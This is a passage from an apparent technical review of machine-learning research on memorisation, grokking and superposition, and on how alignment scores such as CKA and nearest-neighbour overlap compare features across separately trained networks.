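The figure of 3.6 bits comes from much smaller networks, the largest with one four-hundredth as many parameters. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other architectures or training methods. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) applied a similar method to small transformers and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and counted only the information in the labels, which may explain some of the difference. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 0.8 gigabytes, leaving it even further from being able to memorise most of its data.

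Larger models provide some indirect evidence. Morris and colleagues used their small networks to derive a formula that predicts how well someone could guess from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training set. They then tested the formula by training models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models predicted to score 0.95 scored 0.98 and 0.96, and those predicted to score 0.55 scored 0.53 and 0.55. The predictions were worse in the middle of the range, where models predicted to score 0.75 scored 0.66 and 0.71. The formula also predicts that guesses about an average passage will be no better than chance for models with more than about 100 training tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model has nearly 1,900.

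### Recurrence or lack of space

Adam Jermyn's work on toy networks suggests a different explanation for the change to general features. Henighan and colleagues had found that such networks memorise small training sets and learn general features from large ones. Jermyn tested two hypotheses they had suggested about what determines the training set size at which networks switch from one to the other.

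The first was that memorisation ends because memorising more examples requires larger weights. If so, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, should make general features appear with smaller training sets. Jermyn varied the weight decay and found that general features still appeared at the same training set size.

The second hypothesis was that a network can learn a general feature only after seeing it several times in different combinations, because nothing in the data distinguishes two features that have appeared only once, in the same example. If so, general features should emerge after a fixed number of appearances per feature, however rare the features are. Jermyn varied the features' frequency and found that general features emerged once each feature had appeared about ten times. A feature present in one example in a thousand therefore needs about 10,000 examples, while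 one present in one example in a hundred needs about 1,000.

These results point to recurrence rather than pressure on the weights. However, they don't rule out a role for capacity in bits, because a rule that general features appear once the data reach about a million bits would have fitted almost as well. With 10,000 possible features, specifying which ones an example contains takes about 111 bits if ten are present and 803 if a hundred are. The 10,000 examples needed in the first case therefore hold about 1.1 million bits, and the 1,000 needed in the second hold about 0.8 million. (The features' values add the same amount to both, since there are 100,000 feature appearances in each case.) The number of examples falls by a factor of ten, but the information falls by less than a third.

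The weight decay experiment doesn't settle the matter either, since limiting the size of parameters doesn't limit how many bits they can store. A better test would change the number of parameters while keeping the features' frequency fixed. Jermyn trained wider networks, which have more parameters, and found that results for different frequencies lined up less well. He concluded that recurrence might not be the full explanation.

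The two accounts can be reconciled if lack of space stops memorisation and recurrence determines whether anything general can replace it. Each network with two hidden dimensions has about 30,000 parameters, so we can convert the sizes at which it changed its behaviour into bits of data per parameter, leaving out the features' values:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean memorisation ends | 2.6 | 0.4 |
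| General features appear | 19 | 74 |

Clean memorisation broke down at or below the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers, though this may be partly because the networks had a layer only two neurons wide. General features appeared only when the dataset was far too large for the networks to store. On datasets of intermediate size, the networks had lost the benefits of clean memorisation but hadn't yet learned general features.

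In random strings, nothing recurs more often than it would by chance, so the intermediate stage would never end. Ordinary text repeats common words and grammatical patterns even in a small sample, so the network can learn general features as soon as memorisation stops helping. This would explain why the text experiments had no comparable gap.

### Generalising with room to spare

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network first fits its training set almost perfectly while doing badly on new cases, and learns the general rule much later. Morris and colleagues associate its onset with the moment when a network's capacity is full. Song and Ye tested whether capacity explains which networks grok.

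The researchers trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number p, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to p − 1. Each network was trained on half of all possible problems and tested on the rest. For p = 107, memorising the answers to the 5,671 training problems takes at most about 38,000 bits. On the capacity hypothesis, any network with more capacity than this might memorise first and grok later.

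A network with about 137,000 parameters could store about 2.8 times as many bits as it needed, yet at least one of its ten training runs generalised without a delay. Song and Ye counted a network size as grokking only if all ten runs showed a delay. At this prime, all ten runs did in a slightly larger network.

One study explains grokking, in which a network generalises only well after it has memorised its training data, by comparing how quickly networks can do each. It measured how long each network took to learn modular division well enough to answer new problems, and how long the same network took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. In small networks, generalising was faster. Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation sped up more, and grokking began at roughly the size where the two times were equal. Across ten prime moduli, the rank correlation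 between that size and the size at which grokking began was 0.99, although grokking consistently began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

The time needed to memorise depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12 × e^(11f) passes through the data

By this formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, while filling half takes about 3,100. Because memorising becomes so slow, limited capacity can favour general features well before a network is full. This supports a modified argument from scarcity, in which the scarce resource is training time rather than space.

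*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the subject, describes work by Saxe and Sodhani in which the solution that a network learns fastest tends to dominate. This helps to explain why a network can settle on a general solution instead of memorising. Every example that shares a pattern pushes the weights in a consistent direction, whereas a fact about one example affects them only when that example comes up. Recurrence therefore makes a general feature quicker to learn, as well as making it possible.

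The grokking results are specific to small networks and simple arithmetic. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, the crossing point still roughly predicted which networks would grok first, but it typically overestimated the size at which grokking began by a factor of about 2.7. Their measure of generalisation time may also include some memorisation. Even so, these networks learned general features when they had room to memorise, so a shortage of capacity is not necessary for general features. The results with random strings show that it is not sufficient either.

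*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also looked at grokking, using a sparse autoencoder to track the features of a small network as it learned addition modulo 53. From each feature's share of the total activation, it calculated an effective number of features,

F = e^H

where H is the entropy of those shares. A hundred features with equal shares give F = 100, while a few dominant features give a much smaller number. The effective number dropped sharply at the moment the network began to generalise. The paper's interpretation is that many overlapping features stored individual answers until the network reorganised around a compact rule.

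This fits a position between the argument from scarcity and the objection. Memorised features come first, and general ones later displace them. But the network had already fitted its training problems, so a lack of space was not why it reorganised. Song and Ye cite Varma and colleagues' explanation that the general solution is slower to learn but needs smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it.

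Weight decay did not affect the point at which Jermyn's networks changed. This may be because a rule for addition covers every case, while Jermyn's networks could represent only about five of their 10,000 general features. Replacing memorised cases with so few features saves much less, because most of the data remain unexplained.

The evidence from superposition is preliminary. It comes from one small network, and F would also drop if the network kept its memorised features but used them less.

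### Why accurate networks still memorise

Even a network that has learned good general features may do better if it also memorises. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a mathematical argument for this that doesn't depend on superposition or limited capacity. The argument concerns long-tailed data, where a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species seen from different angles and in different surroundings.

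In a sample of n examples, some kinds of example will appear only once. Memorising the label of such an example helps with later examples of the same kind if that kind makes up about one in n of all examples, but is useless if the example is an outlier whose kind will almost never occur again. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorise the useless labels as well to avoid missing the useful ones.

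Feldman proves that the expected error is at least

best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

where τ is roughly how common a kind is likely to be, given that it appeared once in the sample. He works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong. Its error is therefore about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above the best possible error of about 15%.

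In this argument, a label counts as memorised if a learner usually gets it right when the example is in the training set and usually wrong when the example is left out. This definition doesn't require the network to store the whole example, and it allows memorised and general features to overlap. A feature learned from one photograph of a rare parrot is memorised in the sense that it responds to a single training example, but it may help the network recognise other parrots of that species.

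As evidence, Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by preventing a network from memorising individual labels. In one set of experiments, such a method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The method may have lowered accuracy for other reasons too.

The argument also assumes that a learner often can't predict the label of a rare kind without having seen an example. Good general features weaken this assumption, because a network that has learned what birds have in common may recognise an unfamiliar species. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later theorems in which learners must also memorise single examples, but cautions that it is unclear how far these theorems apply to typical datasets.

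*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns the rule for turning "jump" into "jumped" but has to memorise the exception that "go" becomes "went". Memorising the exception can protect the rule, as *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out, because a network that forced both verbs into one pattern might get regular verbs wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare items can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

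This is a problem for anyone who expects better networks to converge on identical features. Separate samples contain different rare kinds, so two networks trained on them could be as accurate as possible and still have memorised different things, even if they share features for the common kinds.

### Separating memorisation from reasoning

If a network has both a general core and a memorised remainder, researchers might be able to remove one and leave the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose training data is public.

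They divided the model's weight matrices into components and estimated how sharply the loss curves when each component changes. A component that many inputs use has moderate curvature for all of them. One that helps recite a single passage may have very high curvature for that passage and almost none for anything else. Suppose the first kind has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 inputs, while the second has a curvature of 100 for one input and zero for the others. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so components used for memorisation look flat when the curvature is averaged over many inputs.

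Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest components from parts of three layers. The model had previously recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, and afterwards it recited 3.4%. For a separate set of famous quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
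| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised such sums, or that precise calculation may need components that few other tasks use.

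The edit barely changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but cut it by 78% on a rarer one, companies and their chief executives. Recurrence therefore seems to matter in a large language model too. Common facts may use widely shared components, while rare ones may depend on specialised components that the edit removes.

A second experiment used an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for about 82% of those images and the true label for about 11%. After the edit, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned general features that applied to most of the mislabelled images, and the memorised labels had overridden those features without replacing them.

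The separation is a matter of degree. In one layer of the language model, the flattest half of the directions responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) takes a more direct approach, reserving certain neurons for memorisation during training. In small-scale experiments, this confined much of the memorisation of repeated passages to those neurons, but it worked less well when a passage didn't consistently activate the same reserved neurons.

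Merullo and colleagues call the specialised components idiosyncratic, meaning that few inputs use them. A second model trained on the same facts might still have equivalent components. Their method also works on directions in the weights rather than features in the activations, so it can't show whether two networks have memorised the same things or represent general concepts in the same way.

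## What similarity scores show when features are packed

In their experiments, Merullo and colleagues looked inside one network at a time. Much of the evidence about what separate networks share comes from alignment scores, which depend on how the features are arranged as well as what they represent. For several common scores, we can calculate how much the arrangement affects the result.

### How packing lowers a score

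Liu and colleagues worked out how superposition affects three scores for comparing networks that hold the same features. Linear CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) both compare the networks' tables of similarities between inputs. Linear regression predicts one network's activations from the other's.

Suppose the first network's activations are Az and the second's are Bz, where z lists the feature values. In the first network, the similarity of two inputs z and z′ is

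(Az) · (Az′) = zᵀ(AᵀA)z′

The matrix AᵀA is a table of the overlaps between feature directions, with aᵢ · aⱼ in row i and column j. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, with an average of zero, their values average out over many inputs. CKA and RSA then both approach

Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)(bᵢ · bⱼ) / √[Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ (bᵢ · bⱼ)²]

Only the overlaps remain in this formula. Two networks score 1 only if their tables of overlaps match, apart from an overall scale.

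In the earlier example, two networks represent cats, cars, dogs and trees in a plane as two opposed pairs, but pair them differently. In the numerator, the four terms with i = j contribute 1 each, and the rest are zero because no pair is opposite in both networks. Each sum in the denominator is 8. The features' overlaps with themselves contribute 4, and the two opposed pairs contribute another 4 because each pair is counted twice. The score is 4/8, or 0.5, even though the networks represent the same features.

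Now suppose that both networks arrange the same n features at random, with every entry of A and B an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each direction has a squared length of about m, so the n terms with i = j add up to about nm². The other terms on top cancel on average, because an overlap in one network is unrelated to the overlap in the other. Underneath, the overlaps are squared and can't cancel, and each sum averages nm(m + n + 1). The expected score is therefore about

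nm² / [nm(m + n + 1)] = m / (m + n + 1)

Regression works differently. The first network's m neurons provide m combinations of the n features, and on average they account for a share m/n of the variance of a random combination in the second network. For 1,000 features, the expected scores are:

| Neurons in each network | CKA or RSA | Variance explained by regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
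| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two networks have exactly the same features in every row. Liu and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 features and averaged the scores over 200 pairs of random arrangements at each width. The averages closely matched their theory.

Both networks may have kept all their information despite a score of 0.09. If 16 of the 1,000 features are present at once, the compressed-sensing formula k ln(n/k) gives about 66, so 100 neurons may be enough for a good decoder to recover every feature.

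The last row of the table shows that CKA responds to overlap, whatever its cause. With 1,000 neurons for 1,000 features, a network could put every direction at right angles to the others, and two such networks would score 1. Random directions overlap even when there is room to avoid it, which halves the score. The overlap doesn't affect the regression score, because no invertible linear transformation changes it.

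The formula assumes the two arrangements are unrelated. Networks with similar designs and training may arrange their features similarly and score higher. Liu and colleagues mention that some cells in the visual system respond to the same things across individuals and even species, which suggests that prominent features may reliably have their own neurons. Real features are also correlated. The calculation is therefore best read as showing how low a score can fall without any difference in content, rather than as predicting the score of a particular pair.

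### When networks that share less score higher

Packing can also put pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose each network has 1,000 features and a share u of them is common to both. Only shared features contribute to the top of the fraction, so with random arrangements in networks of m₁ and m₂ neurons, the expected score is about

u √[m₁/(m₁ + 1,001) × m₂/(m₂ + 1,001)]

If 50 features are present at once, k ln(n/k) is about 150. Compare a network three times that wide, with 450 neurons, to two others:

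| Second network | Features in common | Expected CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 neurons | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 450 neurons | 700 | 0.22 |

CKA would make the first network look more similar to the one that lacks 300 of its features. Liu and colleagues simulated a setting with these sizes, and their simulations produced reversals of this kind.

### Separating the features before comparing them

If packing lowers similarity scores, one remedy is to unpack the features before comparing networks. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to pack 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were present at once, and trained decoders to recover the true feature values. The networks started from different random weights and learned different arrangements of the features. The more they compressed the features, the worse one network's activations predicted the other's. When the regression used the features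 recovered from one network instead of its activations, the score stayed close to 1 until the layer became too narrow for recovery.

The true feature values in real networks are unknown, so Liu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations alone. These recovered most of the missing alignment as long as the layer was wide enough. But Liu and colleagues had set the autoencoders to the correct number of features and the correct number present at once, numbers that researchers don't know in practice.

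The test on real networks is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared layers of two families of vision models, DINO and CLIP, on 50,000 photographs. For most pairs of layers, an autoencoder's features from one model predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's own activations did. We would expect this if both models packed shared features differently. But Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders jointly, and part of the training loss measured how well features from one model reconstructed the other's activations. The autoencoders also had twice as many features as the layer had neurons. The better prediction on held-out photographs could therefore be partly because there were more features to predict from and they had been trained partly for this task.

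*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* trained its autoencoders separately, which avoids this problem. It also used a stricter score that pairs individual neurons and averages their correlations. Packing reduces this score even when the overlap is simple. If one network has a neuron for a single feature and the other has a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two more, their best correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. In toy networks with 64 features, almost every neuron's best match was below 0.5, even when the comparison included only features that both networks represented.

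Comparing the autoencoders' features instead of neurons greatly increased the similarity score in toy networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it in networks with 8, probably because the 8-neuron networks had few features in common. If so, the lower score supports the method, because separating the features should not make networks with different content look alike.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found the same approach useful for comparing nearest neighbours. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of 30 representations, from text, image, combined text-and-image and language models. Two models usually shared more of their ten nearest neighbours when compared on the autoencoders' features than on the original activations, especially when one was a text model and the other an image model. The few exceptions were mostly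 between models of the same kind of data.

### What unrelated networks score

Superposition can make networks with identical features look different. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) studies the opposite error, in which unrelated networks look alike.

If two networks produce d numbers of pure noise for each of N inputs, their expected CKA score is about d/(d + N). It isn't zero because CKA counts each input's similarity to itself, which is high in both networks. With 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 0.2 for networks 256 neurons wide and 0.8 for networks 4,096 wide. Real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so their chance score is usually lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance score for nearest neighbours stays at about 0.01 whatever the width, because it depends only on the number of neighbours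 and inputs.

Depth also inflates scores when researchers report the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, because deeper models have more pairs. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, unrelated models with 128 layers had a higher maximum CKA than unrelated models with two layers.

Their correction, which they call null calibration, shuffles the inputs of one network so that each photograph is paired with a random caption, and then recalculates the score. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, so is the recalculated one. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance produces. With τ as the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

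(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative

where s is the original score. For example, if s is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of image and caption data as Huh and colleagues. Linear CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards, and they saw no systematic increase with size within individual model families. The correlation for a score based on rotating one set of activations onto the other fell similarly, from 0.89 to 0.39. The nearest-neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same contrast, though shared neighbours rose only for the larger video models.

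A further test found that models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships, which they called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. This hypothesis is weaker than the platonic one, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

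Calibration corrects the low end of the scale by estimating how unrelated networks would score. It doesn't estimate how networks with identical features would score, and superposition can push that score far below 1. Networks with a low calibrated score may therefore still share features.

### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself might have removed the trend in CKA. The chance score for CKA varies from layer to layer because it grows with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its activations vary substantially. When researchers calibrate the maximum score over layers, the layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold, but the highest real score may come from other layers.

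Suppose a small model has a maximum score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.38. A larger model has a maximum of 0.55, but the very high effective dimension of one of its layers raises the threshold to 0.35. Its calibrated score is 0.31, so alignment seems to have fallen. If the 0.55 came from a pair of layers with a threshold of 0.20, calibrating that pair alone would have given 0.44, and alignment would have risen.

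Shi, Han and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 to 1, before and after calibrating the maximum:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the original scores grew faster than the chance scores. When Shi, Han and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend in CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in global geometry "remains open".

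This is a good reason not to treat the disappearance of the trend as settled, but it is weak evidence that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend, and keeping the same sign is an easy test to pass. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum was also predicted to preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but it too reversed the trend.

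The way researchers prepare the activations can matter as much as the calibration. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each list of activations to length one. With clipping, CKA at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models had a correlation of 0.70 with model size, and the nearest-neighbour score had a correlation of 0.84. Without clipping, both scores fell as the models grew, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. The nearest-neighbour trend withstands calibration better than the CKA trend, but in this family it depended on a processing choice unrelated to shared concepts.

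### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) makes a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference between the two scores could come from locality or from the use of exact distances.

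To separate them, You and colleagues devised a global score that ignores distances. For each network, they joined the inputs into one tree, adding the shortest links first and skipping any between inputs that were already connected. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. Across 204 pairs of the same kind, it generally rose with model size after calibration and had a correlation of 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour score.

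They then made both scores depend on distance. A shared link between two inputs counts as

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ now sets how much disagreement is tolerable. A link whose lengths differ by 10% counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, as 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and as almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these settings, the nearest-neighbour score kept on average 86%, 39% and 6% of its value, and the tree score fell at nearly the same rate. The rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, much more than on distances.

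The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a tree built this way always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the tree score mostly measures nearest-neighbour agreement. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in almost every pair of models, but no trend with model size has been established.

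Superposition would also make networks disagree about distances. If two networks pack the same features in unrelated random directions across m neurons, the distance between a given pair of inputs will typically differ by about 1/√m of its value from one network to the other. For 1,000 neurons that is about 3%, enough to reduce the strictest of these three scores to about 23% of its value even though both networks represent the same features. The measured figure is lower, at 6%, so this simple kind of packing wouldn't explain all of the disagreement.

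The mismatch also does not appear to come from models ranking distances in the same order but stretching them differently. When Shi, Han and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from another's, replacing a straight line with the best increasing curve explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch. The rest was scatter, which could come from interference or from features that only one model has.

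Packing should change an input's nearest neighbours less than it changes the distances between inputs. Suppose each input contains ten of 1,000 features in equal amounts, and two networks each pack the features into 100 neurons. Two inputs with five features in common have a similarity of about 0.5, give or take 0.1 for interference, so both networks will place them close together. Most pairs of randomly chosen inputs have no features in common, so their similarity is almost entirely interference, which differs between the networks. CKA includes all these pairs, while the nearest-neighbour score mostly leaves them out.

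Bangachev and colleagues proved a more careful version of this. If interference and training noise are small enough, an input's neighbourhood depends almost entirely on how many features it shares with other inputs, though the models may still differ in global geometry. They also found that directions in their autoencoders' dictionaries overlapped less in wider models. Scores may therefore rise with width partly because interference falls, as well as through the chance effect that Gröger and colleagues identified.

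Packing can also affect nearest-neighbour scores, because interference can easily swap an input's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours. This matters more when the data contain many similar inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384. The typical share of ten nearest neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. The share expected by chance fell faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the models still agreed far more than unrelated ones would. But with more photographs to choose from, the nearest ones are more alike, so the models must make finer distinctions to agree on them. The score barely fell for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting points.

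This could mean that vision and language models share features for broad categories but not for fine detail, that captions omit the detail, or that interference hides it. The theorems of Liu and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only linear CKA, RSA and linear regression. Liu and colleagues leave to future work a formal analysis of nearest-neighbour scores, which Huh and colleagues use for their main evidence.

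### Inferring shared features from a score

An alignment score depends on both how many features two networks share and how they arrange them, so a single score can't separate the two. With random arrangements of 1,000 features, we would expect a CKA of 0.09 both from two 100-neuron networks that share every feature and from two 500-neuron networks that share only 273. If the first two networks grew to 500 neurons each, their score would rise to 0.33 without either learning anything new.

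Rising scores are therefore no better evidence that networks are acquiring the same concepts than low scores are that their concepts differ. Calibration can rule out chance as the cause of a score, but it can't show which of these explanations is right. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general point that every claim of similarity assumes that certain changes to a representation leave it equivalent, so different scores test different hypotheses.

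Two networks can also get a high similarity score when most of their features are memorised and not shared. This matters most for the objection that networks fill their capacity with memorised cases. Suppose two networks share 1,000 general features, and each has also memorised a million passages that the other never saw. If the test inputs include none of those passages, the memorised features all stay inactive, and the score is the same as if the networks had memorised nothing. A test on about a thousand Wikipedia captions is very unlikely to reveal these unshared features.

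Testing networks on rarer material addresses the problem more directly. Bangachev and colleagues sorted English words by frequency into groups of 500 and measured how well language models and text-embedding models agreed about the neighbours of the words in each group. Agreement was consistently lower for rarer words, even among words of the same grammatical type or words that the models process as a single token. The shortfall in agreement grew roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, so it roughly doubles when a word is four times rarer.

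Bangachev and colleagues interpret the lower agreement between models about rare words as noise. On their account, the models learn the same features of each word but estimate them less accurately from fewer examples. However, models would also agree less about rare words if they shared a core of common features and memorised different things about those words. Researchers have to match the features of two models one by one to tell these explanations apart.

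## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Matching features one by one can show whether two networks have the same features, even if those features lie in unrelated directions. It also tests the weakest step in the objection from superposition, the inference that memorised features differ in content from one network to another.

### Matching neurons

The simplest method is to look for neurons in different networks that become active on the same inputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five language models that share the design of OpenAI's GPT-2. The models had the same training data but different random seeds, which set their starting weights.

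For each neuron in one network, Gurnee and colleagues calculated its correlation with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match in each network. The best of many thousands of matches can look good by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess correlation = average over the other networks of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons)

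"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed in the medium-sized network, and 4.16% passed in a smaller network.

These figures are low for networks with the same design and data, but superposition makes neurons match poorly even when the networks have identical features. The count of matching neurons is therefore closer to a lower limit on the number of shared features than an estimate of it.

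The universal neurons behaved as we would expect if each represented one feature. They were inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few, and usually had a clear interpretation. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss.

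### Why autoencoders disagree about one network

Sparse autoencoders should be better suited to this comparison, since they are designed to recover the features that neurons mix together. But an autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two trained on the same network can learn different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then matched the two autoencoders' features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

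Each entry has one direction for detecting a feature and another for reconstructing it. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if both directions matched it to the same entry in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared, and only 30% were shared for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries. Each comparison used the same network, so all the disagreement came from the autoencoders.

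Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched entries still had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The overlap between dictionaries decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B, the version trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of the entries closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct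 activations well without having found a reproducible set of features.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that the dictionaries eventually agree if the autoencoders have the same objective, the data are representative, training approaches the best solution for the data, and only one dictionary is best, ignoring the order of its entries.

The condition that there is only one best dictionary can easily fail. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position in a plane. One autoencoder's dictionary has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another's has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct any point exactly using at most two directions, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions or on one of them. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

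In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2's activations with different seeds and measured how often each entry in one dictionary reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. As a group, the unstable entries still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. This suggests that the autoencoders found the same structure but divided it differently.

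### Subtracting the autoencoder's own variation

To learn how many features two networks share, we have to correct for disagreement between autoencoders. Suppose an entry has probability r of reappearing when someone trains a second autoencoder on the same network. If two networks share a fraction s of their features, and shared features are as easy to recover as others, the expected match rate between networks is s × r. Therefore

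s = match rate between networks / match rate within one network

A 30% match rate between networks would suggest that they share a third of their features if r is 90%, but three quarters if r is 40%.

Both rates must come from the same matching rule. Paulo and Belrose's 42% isn't a suitable baseline for different networks because it depends on comparing directions, which are not directly comparable across separately trained networks. Researchers usually check instead whether two entries activate on the same text.

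In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on four language models with roughly a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They matched each entry in one autoencoder's dictionary to the entry in another's whose activations correlated best with its own. The median correlation was 0.45 between different models and 0.77 between two autoencoders trained on the same Qwen3 model.

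The autoencoders' own variation therefore explains some of the mismatch between models, but probably not all of it. The baseline comes from only one pair of autoencoders on one model, and it doesn't correct for every effect of superposition. Both Qwen3 autoencoders worked with the same arrangement of features. Another model may pack the same features differently, which could cause an autoencoder to split or merge them differently, so part of the remaining mismatch could still come from the arrangement rather than from different features.

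The correction matters most for rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable entries were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Descriptions of unstable entries also referred to fragments of words more often, and 38.9% of them contained "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the same pattern across the literature, with frequent, clear features tending to recur between seeds and rare or context-specific ones often failing to. However, Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched entries that were active more often than the average shared entry.

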